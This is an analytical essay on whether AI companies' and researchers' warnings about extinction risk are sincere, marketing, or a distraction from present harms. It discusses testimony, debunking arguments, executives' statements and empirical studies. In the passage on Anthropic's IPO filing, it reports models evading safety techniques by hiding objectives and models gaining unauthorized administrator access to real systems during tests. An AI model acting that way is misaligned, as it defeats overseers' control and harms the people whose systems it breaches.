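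A critic who discounts a warning completely treats the speaker as someone who would warn whether or not the danger was real. This returns the listener to the initial 20%, not to zero, because the critic has removed one reason to believe in the danger without giving any reason to disbelieve in it. Whether 20% was a sensible starting point depends on the arguments about the danger, such as the five premises.

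The calculation also applies to people who profit from reassuring the public. Suppose an investor in AI companies would call AI safe with probability 0.9 if it is safe and 0.7 if it is not. A listener who thought there was a 20% chance that AI is unsafe should lower that estimate only to about 16% after hearing the investor's reassurance.

All these numbers are invented. Nobody has measured how often AI executives would warn about a danger that did not exist, and a critic and an advocate could fill in the table very differently. The example also treats the danger as either real or not, when people disagree about its size, timing and form.

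The 71% figure also depends on the assumption that the expert who makes a sacrifice knows something about the danger. Making a sacrifice is good evidence of sincerity, but sincere people can be mistaken. In *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, the philosopher Kevin Klement (2002) considers a politician who takes a position on gun control even though she loses campaign contributions by doing so. People might admire her courage, but they would be wrong to infer from it that her position is correct. Advocates who have given up money or jobs to warn about AI deserve more trust in their honesty, but their expertise needs separate evidence.

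Experts also influence each other. If two disinterested experts reach their views independently, their warnings should raise the listener's belief from 20% to 80%. If the second only repeats the first, belief should stay at 50%, where the first warning left it. The signatories of the May 2023 statement had presumably read many of the same papers and talked to many of the same people, so a reader can't treat each signature as independent evidence. Shared motives cause the same problem. If the heads of three companies all gain from warning, the third warning adds little to the first.

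### What a debunking argument has to prove

Some critics argue that people believe in AI risk for reasons unrelated to whether it is real. Philosophers call this a debunking argument. It goes further than dismissing what an expert says as biased, because if it succeeds, it undermines the belief of everyone who holds it for those reasons, including people who are sincere.

A careless debunking argument commits the genetic fallacy, the mistake of judging a belief true or false by its origin. The Blog of the APA's *Why the Genetic Fallacy is Not a Fallacy* (2021) gives an example. Nazi Germany was the first country to ban smoking in public places, and its scientists were among the first to link smoking to cancer. When Western countries later considered bans, the tobacco industry drew attention to this history. The history was accurate, but it did not change the fact that smoking causes cancer.

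A debunker has to show that the cause of a belief is unconnected to the truth. As Klement points out, a person may believe that the cat is on the mat because it is there and they can see it. That cause is an excellent reason to trust the belief. Lewis therefore went too far in thinking that a belief is worthless if causes alone can account for it.

A critic who tries to debunk the belief in AI risk by pointing to its cause must first show that the alleged cause produced the belief. A possible motive is not enough. Turing, Wiener and Good gave their warnings decades before chatbots were sold, so today's commercial interests cannot explain where the idea came from, though they might explain why companies repeated it in 2023. A safety researcher who is paid to study AI risk may have chosen the job because they were already worried, in which case the salary did not create the worry. Critics who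 blame ideology instead of money must likewise show that ideology caused the belief.

The debunker must also show that these people would have held the belief whether or not it was true, like the expert in the table who would warn either way, and must address any good reasons for the belief that do not depend on its origin. Someone might first hear about AI risk from a company's publicity and later accept it after reading Russell. Philosophers of science distinguish how a person comes to an idea from what justifies it, and Ward (2010) notes in *The Value of Genetic Fallacies* that the genetic fallacy is traditionally defined as confusing the two.

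Even a debunker who does all this has shown only that the belief is unjustified. Klement compares an unreliable source of belief to a magic eight-ball, a toy that answers yes-or-no questions at random and is right about half the time. A source counts against the truth of a belief only if it is "anti-reliable", meaning that it produces false beliefs much more often than true ones, and Klement thinks such sources are rare. A critic would need to show that people are especially likely to warn about AI when it is safe. Greed or a taste for attention does not establish that, since both would lead people to warn whether or not AI is safe.

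### The charge of crying wolf

A speaker's track record and motive are separate kinds of evidence, and Goldman lists them separately among the things a layperson can use to choose between rival experts. Forecasters can be repeatedly wrong or right whether or not they have something to gain.

The most common complaint about advocates' record is that they have raised false alarms. At the New York Times's DealBook Summit in December 2024, the columnist Kevin Roose said people were starting to discount advocates' predictions because AI systems "keep being released and keep not ending the world". Sarah Guo, a venture capitalist on the same panel, added that people had once considered everything from trains to electricity the end of the world.

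If the charge is accurate, each false alarm is a reason to raise the table's estimate of how often advocates warn when there is no danger. Enough false alarms would make new warnings worthless as testimony, whatever the advocates' motives. But listeners would again return to their prior estimate of the danger. The danger could still be real, as it was in Aesop's fable when the villagers had good reason to ignore the boy who cried wolf.

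Advocates reply that they have made few predictions specific enough to have failed. The two statements of 2023 gave no date for a catastrophe. Hinton said that year that AI smarter than people might arrive in 5 to 20 years, or between 2028 and 2043. Critics often mention that OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-2 in 2019, but the company was worried about misuse such as misinformation, not extinction. Advocates add that people can call for precautions without predicting disaster, as they do when they buy fire insurance.

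They have a good answer to Guo as well. Some Victorian doctors feared that the motion of trains would drive passengers mad, a far smaller danger than the end of humanity. When plaintiffs in a 2008 lawsuit claimed that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, might create a black hole and destroy the Earth, physicists publicly explained why it would not. AI researchers have not agreed that the warnings about AI are wrong, and some of the most prominent have given such warnings themselves.

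The reply is mostly right, but the charge has some basis. In 2023 The Future Society, a nonprofit that works on AI policy, proposed strict requirements for models trained with as few as 10^23 calculations. Meta had already released a model above that threshold, without any catastrophe. This suggests that some advocates wanted to intervene too early, though it was not a failed prediction. Yudkowsky has repeatedly declined to say when he expects disaster, which protects him from being proved wrong about a date but also keeps him from building a record that might persuade skeptics.

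Forecasts of extinction are especially hard to score, because nobody would survive to confirm a correct one. Smaller predictions, such as how fast models will improve or whether they will resist shutdown in experiments, are a better test. Critics have made such predictions too, and on the speed of progress, Ng's "hundreds of years" already looks much less accurate than Hinton's 5 to 20 years.

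## The charge that warnings are marketing

A company can gain from a warning about its own technology whether or not the warning is true. Many critics think frontier companies talk about extinction for this reason. A product that might end the world sounds powerful, and the companies need investors and customers to believe in its power. Brian Merchant and Marc Andreessen both made versions of this charge in 2023. Many more writers made it in the fall of 2026, after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives".

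### How a warning could work as marketing

Critics often call such warnings "criti-hype", a word coined in 2021 by Lee Vinsel, a professor of science, technology and society at Virginia Tech. Richard Seymour's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (Jacobin, 2026) quotes Vinsel's definition, "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". The word describes critics, such as a journalist who believes a company's boasts, worries about them in print and so spreads them. *Cyber: Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All*, a Vice podcast episode about the idea, admitted that Vice's own technology desk was often fond of criti-hype.

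People now use the word for companies as well. Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, an article for the British campaign group Pull the Plug, defines it as "the use of hyperbolic self-criticism to promote the power of tech". This accusation is more serious because companies, unlike gullible journalists, have something to sell.

Critics who use the word this way have roughly four steps in mind:

1. A company, or someone who works there, says that its product could cause a catastrophe.
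2. People who hear this infer that the product is extremely powerful.
3. Journalists report the warning, which gives the company free publicity.
4. Investors, recruits and customers choose the company because they want something powerful.

Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, jokes that AI able to wipe out civilization can surely manage a few work emails. A critic quoted in Techdirt's *The AI Doomers’ Playbook* asks what could appeal more to future employees and investors than a machine that might become superintelligent.

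The second step isn't obvious, because a product can be dangerous without being useful. Most warnings about extinction also concern systems that nobody has built yet, so customers learn little from them about the software on sale today. The reasoning fits investors better, because they are buying a share of future profits. But investors also have to consider that governments may restrict the product, victims may sue, and extinction would make their shares worthless. Reasoning alone can't establish whether a warning makes a company more or less attractive to them.

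### Calo, Ng and Newport

The law professor Ryan Calo made the charge in Undark in 2023, soon after the May statement on extinction. He asked why "Dr. Frankenstein is holding the pitchfork" and gave two answers. One was that companies find it cheaper to discuss a hypothetical threat than to fix the harm they are already doing. The other was that "doomsaying is great marketing", because it persuades businesses, government agencies and schools that they will fall behind without AI. It may also persuade politicians not to regulate too much, for fear that China will get there first.

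Calo thought most of the signatories were genuinely worried, and he counted some of them as mentors and friends. He also rated the danger itself as low, because he saw no obvious path from models that predict the next word to a system that could form a hostile intent or defeat every effort to contain it.

Andrew Ng gave a fuller list of incentives in October 2024, in The Batch's *The Psychology of AI Doom*. Some of them concern regulation, but three are about publicity:

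- Entrepreneurs can interest investors by saying that their technology is powerful enough to destroy the world.
- Frightening predictions are a cheap way to get people talking about a person or a company.
- A company can present itself as a savior whose products are safe, unlike its competitors'.

Ng also described how someone could become an alarmist without meaning to deceive. A person says something mild about the dangers of AI and receives attention or praise, so they say something stronger. Later they feel obliged to stay consistent with what they have said. Ng said he had seen the first part of this happen, though he named no one. This is a plausible account of how sincere people come to exaggerate, but people who build a following by mocking the warnings can get the same rewards.

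He then limited his own argument. He wrote that any particular person's motives are "hard to guess", so he prefers to argue about what a policy would do. He thought people should be open about their own motives, and declared that he strongly favored open-source AI. In his view, arguments about substance "ultimately carry the most weight". Readers who cite his list as proof that a particular executive is insincere ignore this part of the letter.

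The computer scientist Cal Newport was much angrier. In June 2026 he published an opinion piece in the New York Times about what he called "doom trolling", and a shorter version, *Dear AI Companies*, on his own site. He asked readers to imagine that Ford released a slick report, with an animated graphic, announcing that its pickup trucks might soon burst into flames and that it could do nothing about it as long as less cautious carmakers existed. Newport thought Anthropic had just done the same thing in its report *When AI builds itself*, which discussed coding agents that might improve themselves beyond human control.

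Newport wrote that the companies' conduct is "morally indefensible" whether or not they believe that their products could destroy humanity. He argued that if they do, they must stop at once and devote everything they have to stopping everyone else, and if they don't, they are frightening millions of people to enrich a few shareholders.

The dilemma is a strong argument about the companies' behavior but a much weaker reason to doubt their warnings. A company that believes its own warning and keeps building may be acting very badly, and the warning could still be correct. Companies can also reply that if one of them stops, a less careful one may take its place. Newport mocks this reply with the Ford story but does not refute it. Whether it excuses the companies depends on how much difference a careful company makes. But a sincere person could keep building for this reason, so continuing to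 build does not show that a company is insincere.

Newport wanted AI companies to behave like ordinary consumer businesses and promise that they don't intend to cause existential damage. That would be good advice if the danger were imaginary. He assured readers, as a computer scientist, that people can build very useful AI products without moving toward such harm, but his short post gives little support for this. If he is wrong, his advice would lead companies to hide what they fear. One reader commented under the post that fossil fuel companies did this in the 1970s. Another replied that fossil fuel companies hid the danger and AI companies advertise it for the same reason, to raise their share price. That may be so, but if greed can explain both silence and warnings, it takes further evidence to show which it would produce in AI.

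### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon, who was 27, announced his resignation on X on September 8, 2026. He had worked for three years on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from a very large amount of text, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that he wrote that neither company was "acting responsibly" and that both were racing toward superintelligence that could improve itself. He thought their safety work was inadequate given the pressure to compete, though he did not call it fake. He also thought private companies should not decide by themselves whether to develop such systems. He said he was leaving the industry.

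Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science (research on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), replied publicly the next day. He wrote that Coxon was correct and that people at the company "really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the probability at more than 10% within the next decade. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one.

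Coxon had expected the charge of marketing. He wrote that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and added, "This is not a marketing stunt." He also said that many executives and senior researchers choose their words in the press to sound sensible, but that he heard the same people express fear, according to Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). If he is right, the public warnings are milder than the private ones, which is the reverse of what one would expect from companies using fear as publicity.

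He had also given up money. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that he left Anthropic after four months, two months before he would have gained full rights to his shares. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told her. He still owned shares in OpenAI, but he had just accused that company of irresponsibility in posts that had more than 115 million views by the following evening.

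Critics replied within days. On September 12, the journalist Kat Tenbarge wrote that apocalyptic statements were a "tried-and-true way to build market hype" and to influence regulation (*I don't believe AI will kill us all*, 2026). Zeteo published opposing essays by the AI researcher Nate Soares, who thinks the threat is real, and the technology critic Paris Marx. In *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* (2026), Marx compared the story to a science fiction film and told readers not to treat the industry as the most trustworthy source on where its technology is heading. In Prospect, Ball described extinction as a story that the AI industry itself had imposed (*We're all going to die, but not from AI*), but the early warnings from Turing, Wiener and Good count against that.

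Seymour's Jacobin essay appeared on the same day as Marx's. He asked why Hubinger, a senior employee of a technology giant, would make an "officially sanctioned" statement about extinction, although Stanciuc described Hubinger's reply as unprompted. Seymour accepted that both Hubinger and Coxon meant what they said. He argued that belief in the danger helps to justify building AI, because people who see themselves as conscientious conclude that they must develop it before someone worse does. He also disputed the danger, arguing that language models have no goals of their own.

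So Seymour's charge is about the effect of the warnings, whatever the speakers intend. Coxon's lost shares are good evidence against a charge of greed, but they don't rebut Seymour's, because a sincere warning can still attract investors. Serazio, a professor of communication at Boston College, made the same point three weeks later when he called the warnings part of the industry's sales pitch, "intentional or not". He accepted that the risks could be real and that companies could profit from talking about them.

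This version of the charge is easier to defend, but it gives people less reason to disbelieve the warnings. If Coxon believes what he says and would have stayed silent if he didn't, a company's profit from his words does not make them less credible. The profit could still matter indirectly, because companies might hire, promote and publicize sincere people whose fears help sales, while equally sincere people with duller opinions go unheard. The public would then hear too many warnings, even though nobody had lied. That is a reasonable worry about an executive on a stage or a report with animated graphics, but it applies less well to an employee who resigns and calls his employer irresponsible.

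Jones applied the word "criti-hype" to both Coxon and Hubinger, and complained that journalists repeated their round numbers without asking for evidence. The complaint is fair, since Hubinger's figure was only a personal estimate. But Jones went on to call the existential threat "very real", and gave the example of rogue AI building bioweapons. He objected to the warnings partly because he thought exaggeration makes people take the real risks less seriously.

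Much of the criticism came from the left, but not all writers on the left agreed with it. Two days before Seymour's essay, Futrelle (2026) told readers of The Nation to be afraid and called for aggressive regulation in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*. Earlier that month, Jacobin's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026) discussed *Obsolete*, a book in which the journalist Garrison Lovely takes seriously the prospect of AI replacing people.

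### Which companies warn

If talk of extinction were good marketing for AI, most companies that sell AI would probably use it. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have said that AI could cause extinction, and Elon Musk has warned about AI for more than a decade. But several leaders of the largest technology companies have dismissed the idea.

| Executive | Company | Year | Response |
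|---|---|---|---|
| Mark Zuckerberg | Facebook, now Meta | 2016 | Called fear of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid |
| Jeff Bezos | Amazon | 2018 | Called the idea of an AI overlord "overhyped" |
| Satya Nadella | Microsoft | 2023 | Was "not at all worried" about human-level AI arriving, or arriving fast |
| Jensen Huang | Nvidia | 2023 | Said he had never worried about AI, and compared it to a microwave oven |

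Nvidia is the hardest case for the critics to explain. It makes most of the chips that companies use to train large models, so it profits from almost any belief that AI is powerful. Its chief executive thought the danger was nonsense, yet its market value rose from $421 billion to $3.4 trillion in the two years after ChatGPT appeared, so investors evidently did not need a warning to believe in AI.

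The pattern has exceptions. Microsoft's chief technology officer signed the May 2023 statement, and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that year that humanity could lose control of the technology. The table is also a few years old, and executives may have changed their minds since. But the pattern is hard to reconcile with the claim that the whole industry promotes fear as marketing.

A narrower version of the charge is still plausible. A young company that still has to persuade people of its importance might gain more from a dramatic warning than Amazon would. A company can also stand out by expressing worry while everyone else reassures the public, as Ng's remark about saviors suggests. Anthropic has long had a reputation for being more cautious than its rivals. This could help it recruit researchers who fear AI, although the same researchers may leave when they think the company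 is not cautious enough, as Coxon did.

The marketing explanation also doesn't easily account for warnings from people with no product to sell. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics without company ties. More than half put the chance of human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, at 10% or more. Alexander adds that several company leaders voiced these fears before they had companies, and concludes that the stories about corporate plots are "clearly false". His evidence shows that companies did not invent the worry and that many people hold it for other reasons, but it doesn't rule out that companies sometimes exploit it.

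### When companies warn

Companies that used fear as a sales tool would also be expected to use it most when they needed money. But in October 2024, while Anthropic was trying to raise funds, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay of about 14,000 words on how wonderful the world could become if AI went well. He wrote it partly to counter his reputation as a "doomer".

The fall of 2026 fits the charge better. Serazio pointed out that both OpenAI and Anthropic were considering an initial public offering (IPO), their first sale of shares to the public, which could value them at around a trillion dollars. Alexander acknowledged that in the same weeks the companies' warnings had "recently crescendoed" and included proposals that they all agree to slow down. But AI had also become more capable, and Mills reported that Coxon pointed to a recent series of cyber incidents at frontier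 companies. If the danger was growing, people would have warned more that fall even if neither company had been considering an IPO.

The proposal to slow down is also ambiguous evidence of motive. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz concluded from Anthropic's IPO documents that the company would slow down only as part of an industry-wide agreement (Mowshowitz 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). Such a promise requires nothing of Anthropic until competitors accept it, so critics are right not to treat it as proof of sincerity. But Mowshowitz also found that Anthropic's core business plan is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. An agreement to slow down could delay that plan, so it is an odd thing to advertise to investors.

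### Sam Altman's changing statements

Altman's record is some of the best evidence that a chief executive's warnings can follow his interests. In February 2015, months before he co-founded OpenAI, he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". That June he told an audience that AI would most likely lead to the end of the world, but there would be great companies in the meantime. Such fears were part of the case for founding OpenAI as a rival to DeepMind, which Google had recently acquired. In May 2023 he signed the statement on extinction.

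His tone then changed. In November 2023 he said, "I actually don't think we're all going to go extinct." His September 2024 essay *The Intelligence Age* did not mention extinction, and the only specific downside he discussed was disruption to jobs. By July 2026 he was describing AI mainly as a contest between democracies and authoritarian governments, according to *Sam Altman renews his ‘democratic AI’ pitch* (Stan, 2026). In October, *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that he thought the benefits of AI justified accepting some harm.

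A cynic would say that Altman talked about extinction when OpenAI needed attention and idealistic recruits, and stopped when the subject began to threaten profits and invite regulation. That suspicion is reasonable, but he may instead have changed his mind as he watched how the models behaved, or kept his beliefs and given in to pressure from investors and lawyers. It is impossible to tell from his public statements which explanation is true.

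Even the cynical explanation causes a problem for the marketing charge. OpenAI needed far more money in 2026 than in 2015, and it was reportedly preparing to sell shares. If warnings about extinction impressed investors, Altman should have been giving more of them. His record is a good reason to distrust both his warnings and his reassurances, but it also suggests that at some point he found reassurance more useful.

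### Whether customers and investors reward warnings

An experiment could settle much of this. Researchers could show investors two descriptions of the same company, only one of which includes a warning about extinction, and ask how much they would pay for its shares. They could run similar tests with customers or job applicants. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment, so both sides rely on indirect evidence.

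Serazio studied more than seventy AI commercials and found themes that included efficiency and the empowerment of entrepreneurs. He describes advertisements that offer AI to organize a book club or write a child's fan letter. The companies apparently thought that convenience would sell better than fear. Serazio also calls AI "deeply unpopular" with the public, which would give them another reason to avoid frightening people.

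Anthropic is an exception. In July 2026 it released a commercial about asking the "hard questions" on AI. *New Anthropic Ad Implies AI Could Kill Us All* (Landymore, 2026) interpreted it as implying that the technology could kill everyone. Because this was a commercial, critics do not need to speculate about whether it was marketing. It shows that at least one frontier company thought talking about the danger could improve its image, probably by making it look honest and responsible. It does not show whether the commercial worked or whether Anthropic believed what it implied.

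Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to delay the general release of its Mythos model, because of the model's skill at hacking, is harder to interpret. A product too dangerous to sell gets a great deal of free publicity, but delaying the release also loses sales. Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents* describes the corporations that license Anthropic's products as scared, and fear does not always lead customers to the last of the four steps.

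The warnings have not put investors off. By Mowshowitz's count, Anthropic had raised $141 billion by the time it filed for an IPO. Seymour's essay appeared with the remark that talk of extinction "hasn't hurt business", which is true but shows only that investors tolerate the warnings. They may have bought shares because the models were useful and revenue was growing, and Nvidia's shareholders did very well without any warnings.

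### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic made its IPO prospectus public on October 26, 2026. A company must file this document, known as an S-1, with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before it first sells shares to the public. In it, Anthropic warned that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and acknowledged that people inside the company shared this concern. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reported that Anthropic also told investors its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives. The company added that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident.

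US law requires a company going public to describe the main risks of the investment, and investors can sue if it misleads them by leaving out something important. Every such company therefore lists risks, as Mills (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, and lawyers have good reason to include unlikely ones. The company's warning of catastrophe may be a legal precaution, though critics could read it as marketing because it appeared in the document used to sell shares.

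Mills called Anthropic's risk factors the wildest in the history of IPOs. They ran to about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing. Length alone means little, because the quantum computing company Quantinuum used 50,400 words, and much of Anthropic's section concerns ordinary matters such as debt and computing contracts. Mowshowitz, who believes that AI could cause a catastrophe, thought instead that Anthropic was downplaying the danger "quite a lot". He found that it mentioned existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, treated most alignment problems as routine, and tried to sound as much like a normal company as possible.

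Both descriptions can be accurate. Anthropic went further than any earlier company, but devoted little of its roughly 300-page filing to extinction. If its executives thought that the prospect of extinction attracted investors, they had good reason to emphasize it there, and they did not. Legal caution could explain some of the restraint, since a company must also avoid exaggerating in a prospectus.

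The filing also suggests that a reputation for caution can cost money. In February 2026 President Trump directed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to allow its use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Nolan reported that Anthropic thought the dispute might lead other customers to delay or cancel purchases. Refusing particular uses is different from warning about extinction, but any commercial benefit from seeming responsible has to be weighed against losses like these.

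A careful lawyer would want the sentence about existential risk in the filing whether the danger was likely or merely conceivable, so investors can learn little from it. The more specific disclosures are better evidence. Anthropic reported that four of its models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. One used a password it had discovered to take administrator access, changed system settings and accessed someone's personal information. Anthropic said it found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks. It had an obvious interest in saying so, and readers have to take its word for it. But few companies that sell software to businesses would choose to advertise the break-ins.

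## The charge that warnings distract from present harms

Ryan Calo thought companies had a second reason to talk about extinction, besides marketing: it costs them less than fixing the harm their products already do. Many critics agree that the warnings draw attention away from people whom AI is hurting now, but they often fail to separate two claims. The claim about intent is that executives talk about extinction to distract the public and lawmakers. The claim about effect is that such talk takes resources away from work on present harms, whatever the speaker wants. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) describes those resources as talent, funding and attention, all of which are limited.

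The claim that people warn of AI risk in order to distract from present harms is separate from the claim that their warnings have that effect. An executive might try to distract people and fail, and a worried professor with no financial stake might distract them by accident. Only the claim about intent is a criticism of motives. The claim about effect is easier to test, because researchers can look at what people worry about, which laws pass and where money goes.

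### The critics' case

*Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, a June 2023 editorial in *Nature*, made two main objections. The first was that the idea of an all-powerful machine pushes countries to compete for it, which encourages investment in technology firms and weakens the case for regulating them. The second was that a narrow group of executives and technologists dominates the conversation while others are left out. The editorial quoted Amba Kak, director of the AI Now Institute, who said that the industry's letters were drawing boundaries around "who counts as an expert". Both objections are mainly about the effects of the warnings. A few weeks earlier, Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), of the Oxford Internet Institute, had responded to Geoffrey Hinton's warnings by complaining of science fiction "dressed up as science" and noting that experts had described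 AI's present risks for years.

Timnit Gebru, who has also criticized the ideology behind the warnings, portrayed the distraction as deliberate. In June 2023, she told RightsCon, a conference on human rights and technology, that talk of existential risk was a diversion tactic. According to Swoboda and colleagues, she also questioned the credibility of people who switch from praising AI's potential to warning of its dangers.

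Alex Hanna, of Gebru's institute, and the linguist Emily Bender gave the fullest list of present harms in their Scientific American article *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. They described discrimination in housing, criminal justice and health care. They wrote that workers lose wages to management software, and that contractors do traumatic, badly paid work labeling data to keep chatbots from producing harmful output. They also listed spreading surveillance, wrongful arrests, misinformation from text generators that looks reliable, and deepfake pornography.

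Hanna and Bender accused corporate labs of using "pseudoscientific research reports" to misdirect regulators, and told the public not to fall for the "maneuver". But they also disputed the danger, arguing that language models understand nothing and cannot reason, and comparing them to enormous Magic 8 Balls. That comparison has become much harder to defend as models have become able to finish increasingly long tasks.

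The critics' view of the danger matters because the charge of distraction depends on whether the threat is real. Any time lawmakers spend on the idea is wasted if AI could never threaten humanity, but a real threat deserves some of their time, and critics could then complain only that it gets too much.

### Whether executives mean to distract

In *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) argued in detail that AI companies deliberately distract from present harms. He works for AlgorithmWatch, which reports on automated decision-making in Europe. He wrote that tobacco companies answered unwelcome evidence by asking for more research, whereas AI companies shift attention to future threats. In early 2023, European politicians were negotiating the AI Act and discussing documented problems such as discrimination and deepfakes. That September,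 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the words of the May statement on extinction and seconds later praised the voluntary rules that AI companies had designed in the United States. Kayser-Bril says she later pushed to weaken much of the Act.

He also offers a precedent, saying that Elon Musk promoted the hyperloop, a transport system that existed only in theory, to block plans for high-speed rail in California.

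These events are consistent with a plan to distract, but ordinary lobbying against expensive rules could explain the weakening of the Act just as well. Kayser-Bril also points out that none of the executives who signed the March 2023 letter stopped work. That is a fair complaint about Musk, but the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic never signed it. Neither Kayser-Bril nor Hanna and Bender cite an internal document or a witness. Kayser-Bril doubts there was a secret meeting and thinks it more likely that executives saw how well the story worked and kept telling it. The best circumstantial evidence is that Sam Altman talked of leaving Europe over transparency rules only days before he signed the May statement on extinction, which suggests that he preferred discussion of the far future to near-term regulation.

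Swoboda and colleagues reply that frightening politicians about AI is a risky way to avoid regulation, because it may lead them to regulate more. They also cite a complaint that whistleblowers filed in July 2024, alleging that OpenAI used restrictive agreements to stop employees from telling regulators about safety risks. A company that wanted everyone to discuss catastrophe would have less reason to restrict its employees in this way, though it might well want to control who spoke.

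### The argument about effects, step by step

Critics have mostly made the distraction argument in opinion pieces and interviews, so Swoboda and colleagues rebuilt it as a formal argument. Its opening premise is that talk of existential risk has four effects:

1. It increases hype and investment in AI.
2. It lets technology executives dominate debates on AI policy while they argue for regulating themselves.
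3. It leads AI companies to frame public discussion around future risks.
4. It leads politicians to aim their bills at possible future systems.

Another premise is that if talk of existential risk has these effects, it distracts from the real harms of AI today. The conclusion follows if both premises are true, but Swoboda and colleagues find them largely unsupported.

They accept that investment rose, but think ChatGPT explains the rise more simply than the warnings do. They also accept that executives are prominent, but attribute this to the power and money executives already had, and note that business leaders in other industries have usually played risks down. They find little evidence that companies steer discussion toward the future. They cite Google's chief executive, who in February 2024 called biased and historically inaccurate images from its Gemini model "unacceptable" while the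 company took the feature offline. Among politicians, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, the bill on catastrophic risk, but signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content. President Biden's executive order covered bias, fraud, disinformation and lost jobs.

They also doubt that warnings about extinction draw attention away from present harms, because attention to one risk can increase attention to others. But they allow that some distraction is possible. For example, someone worried about present harms might prioritize removing bias and toxic language from training data, while someone worried about extinction might think that this would achieve very little.

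Because Risto Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, the paper's choice of examples deserves checking, and some are weak. One executive's embarrassment about Gemini is little evidence of what companies tell legislators in private. Critics can also argue that warnings distract from present harms without relying on all four effects. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* relies on a simpler mechanism, in which people and institutions have limited attention and take cues from each other about where to direct it. Whether this happens with AI has to be measured.

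### What warnings do to readers' concern

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether warnings distract from present harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* reports three online experiments they ran on 10,800 people between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

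Some participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read five about immediate harms or five about benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone would not affect the answers. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how serious each would be.

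People who read the warnings rated AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. If the warnings distracted readers from immediate harms, their ratings of those harms should have fallen. The table shows how far those ratings differed from the control group's.

| Rating of immediate harms | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
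|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | not asked | +0.12 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Most of the differences are positive. Hoes and Gilardi tested many hypotheses, which makes chance findings more likely, and after they corrected for this, only the +0.18 was clearly distinguishable from zero. Only the fall of 0.42 in the second experiment favors the critics. It narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after the correction, and it did not recur in the larger third experiment. Participants in the third experiment also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

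The paper's title is somewhat stronger than its results, which show no *consistent* sign of distraction. Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. Five headlines are also very little exposure compared with years of news. And people can rate every risk as alarming, while a legislature with three weeks left in its session has to choose which risks to address.

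Critics can therefore accept the experiment and keep most of their argument. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that the finding counts against distraction in individual readers, but says it leaves open the effect on institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Gebru, Hanna and Bender's original complaint was about regulators and companies. Some advocates have read too much into the result. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* said the distraction claim "simply is not true", but a survey of readers can't establish that.

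Warnings may not move the public much. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns built on existential risk have failed to mobilize people for long, partly because people avoid thinking about death and can't imagine how the story involves them. If so, distraction is more likely among officials and funders than among voters.

### Laws, grants and news coverage

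Swoboda and colleagues cite an early check on institutions, from late 2023, that used five kinds of evidence. Its author worked in AI governance and leaned toward the advocates.

Policy, Google searches and Twitter followings offer evidence on whether the warnings distracted from present harms. Biden's order and a series of bipartisan bills in Congress addressed those harms. Search interest in "AI ethics" and "algorithmic bias" rose after the spring of 2023, and in a statistical model, interest in existential risk had little effect on most related searches, with copyright as a possible exception. Several prominent critics, including Bender, gained Twitter followers faster during the wave of warnings than before it.

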